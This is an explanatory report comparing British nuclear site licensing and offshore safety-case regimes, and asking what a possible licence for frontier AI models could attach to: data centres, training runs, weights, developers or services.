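# Nuclear site licences, offshore safety cases and what a British frontier AI licence would attach to

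## What do licences and safety cases do, and what is a frontier AI model?

Most businesses in Britain can start work without a safety regulator's permission, but a few need it first. Nobody may run a nuclear power station until the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has licensed the site, and nobody may run an offshore oil platform until a regulator has accepted its safety case, a written argument that the platform's risks are under control. Regulators call this kind of scheme a permissioning regime. Some researchers have suggested a licence for the most capable AI models too. Anyone drafting one would have to decide what it attaches to, which is harder for a model than for a power station.

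### Asking first

British employers are ordinarily subject to a general duty. Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. The employer decides for itself what is practicable, starts work without needing anyone's consent under this section, and answers for the decision later. It can breach the duty even if nobody is hurt, because the duty covers exposure to risk. But an inspector has to discover the exposure, and by then the work is usually under way.

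Under a permissioning regime, the regulator makes its judgment before the company acts. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023), an internal procedure, sets out the sequence. A company asks to start, continue, change or stop an activity. ONR works out whether the company needs a decision before going ahead and, if so, how much evidence that decision requires. Specialist inspectors then examine a sample of the evidence, concentrating on the greatest risks. ONR drafts a decision, puts it through internal challenge, and tells the company.

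The company may have to ask ONR for permission many times during one project. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes "hold points", stages that a company may not pass until ONR releases it. ONR sometimes places them on construction work, even though the half-built plant may pose no immediate radiological hazard, because building first can rule out safer options. Some hold points rest on powers in the nuclear licence conditions, and a company that ignores one of these commits an offence. Others rest on the company's own internal arrangements and have no statutory force, but ONR considers using its formal powers if the company disregards them.

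### The permission and the argument for it

A licence is a permission. ONR's *Nuclear site licensing* explains that ONR grants a company a licence to use a site for specified purposes under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. A safety case is the argument that supports a permission. ONR's *Safety cases*, the current guide for its inspectors, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life.

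In practice, a safety case describes the plant, what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each fault is, which equipment and people prevent it, and where the company's knowledge is weak. The case should deal with a hazard before the risk exists, so its contents change as the project advances. At the design stage it holds mostly claims and intentions, but by the time the plant operates it needs developed arguments and evidence.

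The company writes and owns the safety case. ONR's inspectors assess it, and ONR decides whether to grant permission and enforces its decision. The company may hire specialists for parts of the work, but its own people must understand the case well enough to act on it, since they are supposed to run the plant within the limits it sets. One of the conditions attached to a nuclear licence obliges the company to produce adequate safety cases. The general duty of 1974 still applies, and ONR expects the company to show through the safety case that it has met that duty for nuclear safety.

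Offshore, acceptance of the safety case serves as permission to operate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the government's offshore environmental regulator together form the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Owners and operators prepare the safety cases. The joint regulator assesses them, then inspects installations to check whether practice matches the document. The company must review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary.

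Safety cases can become mere paperwork. ONR issued its current guide in 2026 to replace two older ones, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for a fundamental reset. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR says it wants documents that companies use to run plants safely, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". If this can happen in the nuclear industry after decades of writing safety cases, it could presumably happen among AI developers, who have almost no practice at writing them.

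A company can also publish a safety document when no permission depends on it. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. These plans cover models the companies have yet to build, so they are looser than a safety case for a particular operation. The larger difference from the nuclear and offshore regimes is that most of this risk management is still voluntary.

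### What a licence names

Every licence has to name the thing it applies to, which is called its legal object. The *Authorisations policy* of WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, lists what an authorisation can relate to: a person, an organisation, an activity, a place or a piece of equipment.

Motoring law has separate documents for drivers and cars, since bad drivers and bad brakes are different dangers. Part III of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a road without a licence authorising that person to drive that class of vehicle. The licence attaches to the person, so it still applies when the driver changes cars within that class. Section 47 of the same Act covers the car. Once three years have passed since a car's first registration, nobody may use it on a road unless it has a test certificate from the past twelve months, however good the driver.

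Pubs are an example of licensing a place. Under Part 3 of the Licensing Act 2003, a premises licence authorises the use of particular premises for activities such as selling alcohol, and the location determines which local authority is in charge. The Act's definition of "premises" includes vehicles, vessels and moveable structures. The Act also creates a personal licence, which authorises an individual to supply alcohol in accordance with a premises licence, so the same sale can involve one permission attached to a place and another attached to a person.

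The drafter of a licensing law can choose what a licence attaches to separately from what links it to Britain. A driving licence is issued to a person, but the offence is driving on a road without one. A car built in Japan needs a British test certificate once it is old enough and is driven in Britain, even though no British official supervised the factory. For an AI model, both choices are open.

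### The life of a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, writing software or operating a computer. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager defined the term more narrowly, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety and global security severely. They raised licensing as a possibility but left open whether it was yet warranted or feasible. Their definition is closer to what a safety regulator cares about, but it is harder to write into a licence because, as they point out, nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities. A regulator might have to test a model to learn whether it needed permission.

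**Training.** The developer feeds an enormous collection of text, images or other data through a neural network, which is made of simple, connected calculating units. When the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. It takes less computation but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes the weights.

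Training takes place in buildings, where the chips sit and draw electricity. Developers can split the work between several data centres, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

A training run produces a set of weights, stored as a file that the developer or a thief can copy to another building or country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to stop the best-resourced attackers.

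**Internal testing and use.** Before release, the developer's staff test the model and, increasingly, use it in their own work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers are using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that this internal use affects which products are developed later and how soon, and that existing rules do not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment". A licence that applied only from public launch would not cover this earlier testing and use. Internal use can take place wherever the company has staff and a connection to the weights.

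**Serving.** The developer next builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, are in that surrounding software, so a licence for "the model" alone could miss them. Serving means running the trained model on computers to answer users. A user's question travels over the internet to those computers, and the answer travels back. The weights stay with the company that runs them. The computers do not have to be in the user's country, and the company can run more copies of the same weights at other sites.

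One company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purpose. Developers keep changing their models after release too, so the model behind a product in December may differ from the one tested in June. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. This gives a second set of weights part of the teacher's ability, even though nobody copied the teacher's weights.

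**Publication of the weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable computers can then download, run, alter and share it. Researchers can examine the model properly, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But publication is irreversible. A hosting site can take the file down, which stops casual users, but it cannot remove the copies that people have already made. Users can strip out the safeguards far more easily than they could with a served model, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

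Of these steps, only the original large-scale training needs enormous buildings full of chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run the model can repeat the later steps elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models are harder to train than to use, so many more people can misuse one than create one. This makes it hard to decide when a licence should apply. The training run is the easiest step to find, but the harm may come from a copy, years later and in another country.

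Britain has no frontier AI licence as of December 2026. Parliament could create one that attaches to the data centre, the training run, the model, the developer, or the supply of answers to people in Britain.

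## What does a British nuclear site licence attach to?

A nuclear site licence is granted to a named company for a mapped piece of land and a list of installations. Adding land, building a new kind of plant or handing the site to someone else requires a new licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The rules are in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, as amended.

Under section 1, nobody may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor unless a licence for that site is in force. The same applies to other installations that the government has prescribed in regulations, such as fuel factories and stores for spent fuel. Breaking the rule is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison in England and Wales. The section forbids a particular use of land, so it does not stop anyone from designing, owning or selling a reactor. It also leaves out reactors in ships and vehicles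 and, since September 2024, fusion plants.

### The land, the company and the installations

The licence defines the site by a map. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s guide for applicants, asks for a map with Ordnance Survey grid lines or similar coordinates and a coloured boundary, usually red. ONR wants "no doubt" about the site's limit because the boundary helps to determine where the licence conditions apply and how far the company's liability extends. The boundary normally runs straight down, so buried structures and radioactive material in the ground fall inside it. A site is normally a single area, but ONR can treat neighbouring installations as one site even if a public road runs between them. Since September 2024, a site can also lie under the territorial sea.

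Section 6 requires the Secretary of State, or the Scottish Ministers in Scotland, to keep a public list of licensed sites with maps. A site must stay on the list until 30 years after the last licensee's responsibility for it ends.

Under section 3, only a body corporate, such as a limited company, can hold a licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. ONR presumes that the applicant will be based in the UK and tells companies based elsewhere to seek advice early. A subsidiary must show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with its own authority and responsibility, although its parent may supply money and strategy. The licensee must tell ONR about any change of 5% or more in its ownership or control.

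The company has to control the land as well. Before ONR grants a licence, it expects the applicant to own the site or hold a lease that gives it exclusive occupation. A power station may need several hundred years of secure tenure, since it could run for 60 years or more and then take decades to dismantle. A licence condition then stops the company from transferring its freehold or lease without ONR's consent.

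The licence also lists the nuclear installations that the company may install or operate. A company with a licence for a power reactor cannot start making fuel beside it under the same licence. To enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, it also needs a permit under section 2.

When the land, the company or the list changes, ONR usually "relicenses" the site. It grants a new licence and revokes the old one at the same time, so the site is never without one.

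| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| A different company takes over the site | The new company obtains its own licence, and ONR revokes the old one |
| The company adds a kind of installation that the licence does not cover | ONR assesses the new plant and grants a new licence |
| The site grows | ONR grants a new licence with a new map |
| The site shrinks | ONR varies the existing licence, if the company no longer needs the land for licensed work and nothing on it poses a radiation danger |
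| The company alters existing plant | The licence stays the same, but its conditions control the work |

### How the safety case comes in

The requirement for a safety case comes from the licence conditions, and sections 1 to 6 of the Act do not use the phrase. Section 4 requires ONR to attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety when it grants a licence, and lets it add, change or remove conditions at any later time. If the company breaches a condition, it commits an offence, and so does anyone with duties on the site who was responsible for the breach.

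ONR attaches a standard set of 36 conditions to each licence. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives their wording, and ONR's 2026 guide lists the same 36 numbers and titles. Most of the conditions set a goal and leave the company to work out how to meet it.

Condition 14, "Safety documentation", requires the company to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning. It concerns the company's process, such as how it checks that a case has identified the hazards properly. ONR may ask for copies of the documents. ONR may also approve parts of the arrangements, and the company then cannot change those parts without ONR's approval.

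Condition 23, "Operating rules", contains the duty to have a safety case for a particular operation, as ONR points out in its guidance on condition 14. For any operation that may affect safety, the company must produce an adequate safety case that shows the operation is safe and identifies the limits that its safety depends on. Those limits become the operating rules, and the company must keep to them at all times. If a safety case shows that a reactor is safe only while its coolant stays below a certain temperature, for example, the company breaks its licence if it lets the coolant get hotter. ONR can also approve individual rules, which the company then cannot change on its own.

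Condition 22 covers modifications and experiments. The company must sort proposed modifications by their importance for safety, justify them in writing and, where appropriate, divide them into stages. ONR can require its consent before each stage, and can order the company to halt. Condition 1 defines "modification" as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. Even swapping a worn pump for an identical one falls under condition 22 if it may affect safety, although the company could presumably class it as minor.

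Under Condition 31, ONR can direct the company to shut down "any plant, operation or process on the site" within a time ONR sets, and the company cannot restart it without ONR's consent. The condition does not require ONR to prove a particular level of danger first, but it limits the power to things on the site, where an inspector can check in person whether the company has obeyed.

A safety case can still depend on something outside the licensed site. If a public sea wall protects the reactor from flooding, the wall may stay outside the site, but the licensee has to show in its safety case that the wall will prevent flooding. Licensees commonly agree arrangements for upkeep with the authority responsible for the wall.

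### One reactor from application to clean-up

A hypothetical company, Marram Power, wants to build a reactor on the English coast and sell the electricity. It finds a site, negotiates a very long lease and agrees to pay ONR's costs. It can discuss its plans with ONR beforehand and put the reactor design through a separate, voluntary assessment.

Marram then sends a dossier to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who takes licensing decisions for ONR. The dossier describes the plant, the company's organisation and its right to the land. It includes the site map and a site justification report, which explains why the geology, local hazards and nearby population are compatible with a reactor. Marram also needs finished arrangements for complying with eight of the 36 conditions, including those on training, safety documentation and organisational capability. It can develop its arrangements for the others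 later, as the work requires them.

As a new operator, Marram would probably have to go through "shadow working", a period in which it acts as though it already held the licence while ONR reviews how well its arrangements perform. ONR must also consult the Environment Agency, and will not normally grant the licence unless the agency expects to grant its own permit. ONR can direct an applicant to notify bodies such as the local water company, which then have three months to comment, but it is unlikely to do so for a large power station because those bodies are already consulted during planning.

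If the Chief Nuclear Inspector refuses, Marram has no statutory right of appeal. It can ask ONR to review the process, ask a court to examine whether the decision was lawful, or fix the problems and apply again.

Marram could receive its licence while its site is still an empty field. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, ONR must be satisfied with the safety case for the proposed installation before it grants a licence, but the case can be preliminary at this stage. The 2026 guide requires an adequate site justification report by the time of the grant and leaves the full pre-construction safety report until later. ONR sees advantages in granting the licence as soon as it can, because the company then develops the project under the licence conditions.

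Marram can clear the ground before it has a licence, but it needs one before it places the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. ONR typically puts a hold point there too, so Marram must also submit its pre-construction safety report and wait for permission. Under the Energy Act 2008, Marram may not use the site for anything that requires the licence until the government has approved a programme to pay for decommissioning.

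Further hold points typically follow at commissioning, which includes bringing fuel onto the site, and at first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Marram submits more safety documents for each. The licence has no expiry date.

Suppose Marram replaces the reactor's control system after 20 years. It keeps its licence and follows its arrangements under condition 22. Ten years later it sells the station. The buyer cannot take over Marram's licence and has to satisfy ONR that it can run the site itself. ONR would expect the buyer to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, because they know the plant.

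After 60 years the reactor closes permanently. The licence stays in force while the new owner removes the fuel and dismantles the plant. ONR can take part of the site, such as a car park, out of the licence early if it is clean and no longer needed. The owner applies to delicense the rest of the land at the end of the clean-up. It has to show that nobody will use the land for licensable work. If it also wants its responsibility to end, it has to show that nothing left there poses any danger from ionising radiation.

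### When responsibility ends

The licence and the licensee's "period of responsibility" are separate in law. The period normally begins when ONR grants the licence. Under section 5, it ends on the earliest of three dates:

- ONR gives written notice that, in its opinion, there is no longer any danger from ionising radiation from anything on the site.
- ONR grants a new licence for the same site, to the same company or another one.
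- The Crown uses or occupies the site and the law no longer requires a licence for it.

Marram's period therefore ended when the buyer received its licence, but Marram remains answerable for accidents that happened during its own time.

Revoking or surrendering a licence ends the company's permission to use the site, but does not by itself end its period of responsibility. Section 5 currently allows a licensee to surrender its licence without ONR's agreement, although ONR strongly discourages this. While the company remains responsible, ONR can still direct it to prevent radiation injuries or damage, and an inspector can make it keep notices posted around the boundary.

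ONR usually expects to remove the licence and end the period at the same time. If it removed the licence first, it would have to rely on these directions, which give it less flexible control than the licence conditions do.

### Who pays for an accident

Section 7 also requires the licensee to ensure that no occurrence on the site involving nuclear matter injures anyone, damages other people's property or significantly impairs the environment. Nuclear matter roughly means nuclear fuel and the radioactive material that comes from making or using it. Unlike the general duty of 1974, this duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable. Liability is strict, so if radiation from Marram's fuel injures a neighbour, Marram owes compensation even if it took every sensible precaution. Section 13 allows a defence for hostile action in an armed conflict, but not for a natural disaster, even one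 that nobody could have foreseen.

With limited exceptions, section 12 rules out any other liability for the same harm, so the neighbour could not ordinarily sue the manufacturer of a faulty valve. The neighbour does not have to work out which of Marram's many suppliers caused the accident, because the claim goes to the licensee.

Section 16 caps what the licensee has to pay. The standard cap started at 700 million euros for each occurrence and rises by 100 million a year until it reaches 1,200 million. Lower caps of 70 million or 160 million euros apply to sites specified in regulations, and a cap of 80 million covers some transport. Claimants whose claims exceed the licensee's cap can seek compensation from the government, whose liability is also capped.

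Under section 19, the licensee must have enough money available at all times to meet claims up to its cap. The government must approve the insurance or other arrangement it uses, and a licensee without proper cover commits an offence. ONR does not regulate this cover, but before granting a licence, it checks with the energy department that the cover is in place. Marram could ask to delay the cover until nuclear fuel arrives, since a building site without fuel is unlikely to cause a nuclear accident. ONR would need the Secretary of State's consent to agree.

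People can claim for personal injury for up to 30 years after the occurrence, and for most other losses for up to 10. This is one reason ONR wants site maps to keep showing land the licence no longer covers, perhaps outlined in green. Someone who falls ill decades later may need to know that the land was once part of a nuclear site.

### Past the fence

ONR's power to shut down plant stops at the site boundary, but the company's liability can extend beyond it. Section 7A covers nuclear matter travelling to or from the site in specified circumstances. It also covers matter that was once on the site, unless it has since reached another operator's site, entered certain kinds of transport for somebody else, or ended up in a country outside the international liability arrangements.

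So if thieves stole fuel from Marram and it injured someone in Leeds, Marram would be liable, even though Leeds is outside the licensed site. Condition 5 helps to trace material that leaves the site lawfully. The company must record what it sent, how it packed it and who was to receive it, and keep the record for 30 years, or for 50 if somebody later loses or steals the material. This kind of liability is easier to apply to nuclear fuel than to copies of an AI model's weights, because a fuel rod can be in only one place at a time.

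Section 12 makes compensation payable wherever the injury or damage occurs, including abroad. But section 13 excludes harm inside countries that do not qualify under the Act, and accidents away from the site that happen wholly within another country covered by the liability arrangements.

Section 10 places duties on certain foreign operators, who need no British site licence. For example, if a ship carrying spent fuel from a reactor in a country covered by the arrangements leaks radioactive material in British waters, the reactor's operator may owe compensation under British law, though section 16 limits this by reference to what its home law would require. If the operator is a foreign government, section 17 treats it as having accepted the British court's jurisdiction, but does not allow its property to be seized to enforce a judgment.

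British law can therefore hold a foreign company liable without licensing it or its plant. It relies on nuclear material being physically within British limits and on other countries having agreed to matching rules. Section 10 does not give ONR power to inspect the foreign reactor or shut it down.

### Changes made or proposed in 2025 and 2026

The taskforce that prompted ONR's new guide on safety cases also wanted larger reforms. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by the taskforce's head (Fingleton, 2025), recommended creating a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle major decisions and merging the defence nuclear safety regulator into ONR. These reforms would change who takes the decisions, but none of the review's core recommendations would replace the site, the company or the installations as the things a licence names.

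Fingleton recommended that the government revise its limits on the population around nuclear sites, which he considered outdated because they do not reflect the safety of modern reactors. If the government relaxes them, companies may be able to get licences to build closer to towns.

Early in 2026 the Treasury said the government was taking forward all the recommendations and would immediately put one lead regulator in charge of nuclear projects, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. The government expects to finish by the end of 2027, but this depends on the timetable for legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*.

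The Energy Act 2023 contains new criteria for delicensing, and ONR expects a section of the Act to abolish the right to surrender a licence. Neither change was in force when ONR published its guide in April 2026.

The government also intends to add deep disposal facilities for radioactive waste to the list of installations that need a licence. Such a facility could have its entrance on land and its tunnels under the seabed, some distance away. A line on a flat map would not be enough to define that site, so ONR expects to use three-dimensional coordinates.

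## What does an offshore safety case attach to?

An offshore safety case attaches to an installation, such as an oil platform, and one company is normally responsible for it. The company may not operate the platform in the waters around Great Britain until the regulator has accepted the case. If the company later moves the platform to another field, it needs the regulator to accept a revised case, even if nothing on board has changed.

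Britain began to require offshore safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which the government last amended in April 2026.

### The platform and its duty holder

The Regulations take their definition of an installation from regulation 3 of the Offshore Installations and Pipeline Works (Management and Administration) Regulations 1995. An installation is a structure that someone uses, has used or plans to use, while it stands or floats in the water, for purposes that include looking for or extracting oil and gas through a well, carrying things by pipe, and housing the people who do this work. The 1974 Act's *Application outside Great Britain* Order (2013), which extends British safety law offshore, defines the term in much the same way. Its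 definition excludes wells, pipelines and any structure with a permanent link to dry land, such as a pier.

Whether a structure needs an offshore safety case depends on both its purpose and its position. A wind turbine may stand in the same waters as a gas platform, and the general duties of the 1974 Act apply to both. But a turbine does none of the listed work, so nobody has to write a safety case for it.

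The Regulations divide installations into two kinds. A production installation extracts petroleum through a well or moves it by pipe, and its duty holder is the operator, the company that runs it. Any other installation, such as a drilling rig or a floating hostel for workers, is a non-production installation, and its duty holder is the owner. Here "owner" means the person who controls the installation's operation or is entitled to control it. A bank that holds the title to a rig would not be the owner in this sense if another company had the right to run it.

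Dozens of contractors may work on one platform, but a single duty holder must generally submit its safety case (HSE, *Regulatory proposals for Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore hydrogen production*). The regulator therefore knows which company is responsible for it.

A change of company has less effect than it does at a nuclear site, where the buyer needs a new licence. Under the Regulations, whatever a platform's old duty holder did to comply counts as done by the new one, so the accepted case stays with the platform. The new company would presumably have to rewrite the parts that describe its predecessor's management, and the regulator would have to accept the new version if the change was material.

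### The separate petroleum licence

An oil company also needs a petroleum licence, which gives it the right to look for and extract petroleum in a particular area of seabed. The North Sea Transition Authority, formerly the Oil and Gas Authority, grants these licences. A different regulator judges the safety case, which concerns the structure that the company puts in that area and the people who work on it.

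The licensee and the operator can be different companies. A licensee that appoints an operator must ensure that the operator is capable of doing the job safely, and must then take all reasonable steps to see that the operator meets its legal duties. The safety regulator must tell the licensing authority immediately if it decides that an operator is no longer capable of meeting those duties.

A company needs both a petroleum licence for the relevant part of the seabed and an accepted safety case for the platform before it can start producing oil.

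### Getting the case accepted

The 2015 Regulations call the regulator the "competent authority". For oil and gas, this is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly.

The operator of a planned platform first contacts the regulator well before the safety case is ready, when it sends a design notification. It sends this early enough that it can still change the design in response to anything the regulator raises in the next three months. The regulator must reply, even if it has no comments, but it does not approve the design. For an oil or gas platform, the operator must also send the notification before the company submits its development plan for the field to the Oil and Gas Authority.

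Regulation 17 contains the main prohibition. The operator must ensure that a production installation does not operate in "external waters" unless three things have happened:

- The operator has prepared a safety case with the required contents.
- It has sent the case to the regulator at least six months before operation starts, or later if the regulator allows.
- The regulator has accepted the case.

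External waters are the territorial sea next to Great Britain and the areas of continental shelf that the government has designated. For a drilling rig or other non-production installation, the ban applies earlier, when the owner moves it in those waters to begin work.

A production platform counts as starting to operate when it first drills a well that may release petroleum, or when petroleum first comes aboard through a pipe or well, whichever is sooner. A company could therefore build a platform, tow it out and fix it to the seabed before the regulator accepts its safety case. A nuclear company, by contrast, needs its licence before it pours the first important concrete. The offshore company can spend more before it gets approval, but it risks losing that money because it cannot produce any oil if the regulator rejects the case.

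Regulation 16 lists what the safety case must demonstrate. Under paragraph (1)(a), the company must show that its management system is good enough to keep it within the law and to manage its contractors satisfactorily. Under (b), it must show that it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system. The auditor may be an employee, but must be independent enough of the system to judge it objectively.

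Under paragraphs (c) and (d), the company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and assessed how likely each accident is and what would follow. It must also show that it has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control the risk. The assessment has to include the limits that the weather, the environment and the seabed place on safe operation. Two platforms built from the same drawings could need different precautions if one stood in deeper water or on softer ground.

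The regulator can agree in writing to one safety case for several production installations, even if they have different operators. The case must then describe each operator's management system and emergency arrangements.

If the regulator considers the proposed measures insufficient and notifies the company, the company may not operate the platform until the regulator decides otherwise. The company has a statutory right of appeal, unlike a company that ONR has refused a nuclear licence. The appeal goes to the Secretary of State, who is also one of the two members of the joint regulator for oil and gas, and the original decision stays in force until the appeal is decided. Breaking the Regulations is an offence, and the maximum penalty for an individual includes two years in prison.

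### Checking the equipment

A safety case may describe a fire pump as excellent when the pump does not work, so the Regulations require a verification scheme in which someone independent examines the most important equipment.

The company first lists the platform's "safety and environmental-critical elements". These are the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or contribute substantially to one, and the parts meant to prevent such an accident or limit its effects. They can include computer programs. The scheme also covers certain fire and emergency equipment, even if it is not on the list.

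An independent verifier then examines the equipment, tests it where appropriate, and reviews design documents and work in progress. The verifier must be competent and must not assess anything it has been responsible for. It reports its findings to the company and recommends repairs. The company must take appropriate action and record what it did.

For a production platform, the company must set up the scheme before it finishes the design and maintain the scheme for as long as the platform exists. The verifier helps to draw up the scheme, and the company must record any reservations the verifier expresses. After considering the verifier's reports and reservations, the company must state, when it submits its safety case, that its list of critical equipment and its maintenance plans are or will be suitable.

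The verifier has no power to stop the platform. Under the Regulations, it must tell the company when it finds that the company is breaking the scheme's standards. The company must keep the verifier's reports at an address in Great Britain, so an inspector can later find out whether the company ignored a warning.

### Keeping to the case

Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, regulation 28 requires the company, as duty holder, to ensure that people follow any procedures and arrangements in it that may affect health, safety or the environment. If the case requires two people to watch the control room at night, the company could commit an offence by leaving one person there alone. It has a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety in the circumstances and there was no time to revise the case.

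An accepted case has no expiry date, but regulation 23 requires the company to review it at least every five years, starting from the date the regulator first accepted it. The company has 28 days after each of these regular reviews to send in its summary. The regulator can also order a review at any time.

Regulation 24 requires the company to revise the case whenever appropriate, which includes any material change to the installation. A revision that materially changes the case has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The Regulations don't define "material" generally, but they do classify a few specific changes. Moving a production platform to a new location to operate there is a material change, and so is converting it to a non-production installation. Drilling another well is never a material change, though the company in charge of the well must notify the regulator separately.

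| What the company wants to do | What it sends | Usual minimum notice | Can it go ahead without acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start operating a production platform | A safety case | Six months | No |
| Make a material change to the case | A revised safety case | Three months | No |
| Dismantle a fixed platform | A revised safety case | Three months | No |
| Drill a well | A notification | 21 days | Yes, unless the regulator objects |
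| Work jointly with another installation, in a way that could affect the risks | A notification | 21 days | Yes, unless the regulator objects |

The regulator can also require revisions. It must explain why it thinks each one is necessary and give the company at least 28 days to submit it. If it does not accept a revision, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the platform must then stop operating.

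### What counts as a major accident

The safety case is about preventing major accidents, which the Regulations define largely by the danger to people who work on the installation or in connection with it. A major accident can be a fire, an explosion, a loss of control of a well, a release of a dangerous substance, serious damage to the structure or a loss of stability, if it kills or seriously injures such people or has a significant potential to do so. The definition also covers certain diving emergencies, such as a failure of the divers' life support, and any other event arising from the work that kills or seriously injures five or more of these people.

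A near miss can therefore be a major accident. A gas escape on a crowded platform may hurt nobody if the gas doesn't ignite, but it could easily have killed the crew.

The last item on the list is major environmental damage, which counts if it results from one of the other listed events, apart from the diving emergencies. The Regulations treat a platform that normally has no crew as if people were on board. Without this rule, environmental damage from an oil leak there might not count, since the leak would endanger no workers. *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, an online guide for the industry from Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation, describes protecting the workforce as the primary aim of the Regulations, with greater protection for the sea and coastal economies as a further aim.

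The definition of a major accident barely covers people with no connection to the platform. If an explosion on the platform sank a passing fishing boat, it would almost certainly count as a major accident, but because of the danger to the platform's workers rather than to the boat's crew. If a platform shut down and homes on land lost their heating, the definition would not cover harm to the people living there. Most people an AI model could harm would be in a similar position, since few of them would ever go near the computers that run it.

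### How British law gets out to sea

A platform 100 miles east of Aberdeen is outside Great Britain and beyond the territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Several pieces of legislation together make British safety law apply there.

The Continental Shelf Act 1964 allows the government to designate areas of the shelf beyond the territorial sea. International law gives a coastal state exclusive rights to the oil, gas and other natural resources of its shelf, and the UK exercises those rights in the designated areas. The UK does not own the water above, and foreign ships can sail through it.

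The Health and Safety at Work Act applies beyond Great Britain only where the government extends it under section 84 by an Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers prepare and the monarch formally makes. The 2013 Order extends it to named places and things. Article 4 applies the main parts of the Act to offshore installations, and to activities on them or connected with them, within the territorial sea, the designated areas and the zones for importing and storing gas. Other articles cover things such as wells, pipelines and wind farms.

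Under regulation 4, the 2015 Regulations apply in Great Britain, and outside it wherever the Act applies under the Order's articles on installations, wells and pipelines. They do not extend to Northern Ireland.

The company's nationality makes no difference, because Article 13 of the Order applies the Act to companies wherever they are incorporated, and to individuals whether or not they are British. If a Texan company ran the platform east of Aberdeen without an accepted safety case, it could be prosecuted in any part of Great Britain as though the offence had happened there. The same company would not need the British regulator's acceptance to run an identical platform off Brazil.

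The regulator can also reach the platform. The company must keep the current safety case on board and at an address in Great Britain, and HSE notes that duty holders must provide inspectors with transport, food and somewhere to sleep. If a foreign company refused to cooperate, its large and expensive platform would still be in waters where British inspectors can act.

A few of the duties also apply to operations abroad. A company that must prepare a major accident prevention policy as the duty holder for an installation must cover its installations outside the European Union as well as those in external waters. A UK-registered company must also report to the regulator, on request, about any major accident that it or a subsidiary has had in offshore operations elsewhere in the world, except in the EU. These duties only require the company to write a policy and supply information, not to get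 a British safety case accepted for a platform off, say, Brazil.

### Adding carbon storage and hydrogen

The government wrote the offshore rules mainly for oil and gas. By 2025, companies were planning to capture carbon dioxide from factories and power stations and pump it under the seabed, and some were interested in making hydrogen at sea. HSE considered both dangerous enough to need similar controls. Large quantities of carbon dioxide can suffocate people, and hydrogen catches fire easily.

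The existing rules covered these industries only in part. According to HSE's consultation document, the 2013 Order applied to the offshore injection and storage of carbon dioxide as a gas, but not to carbon dioxide compressed into other forms or to offshore hydrogen production. HSE consulted from June to August 2025 and received 77 responses. HSE (2026) reported broad support for extending the offshore rules and said it would do so.

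Since 6 April 2026, companies have needed safety cases for offshore installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen, as HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains. HSE is the sole competent authority for this work.

The government did not need a new Act of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore Hydrogen Production (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2026), the official record of the main changes, shows that they went through the "negative procedure", under which ministers make the law and it stands unless either House votes it down. A second instrument, which extended the 2013 Order, went through the same way. The process took about ten months from the start of the consultation.

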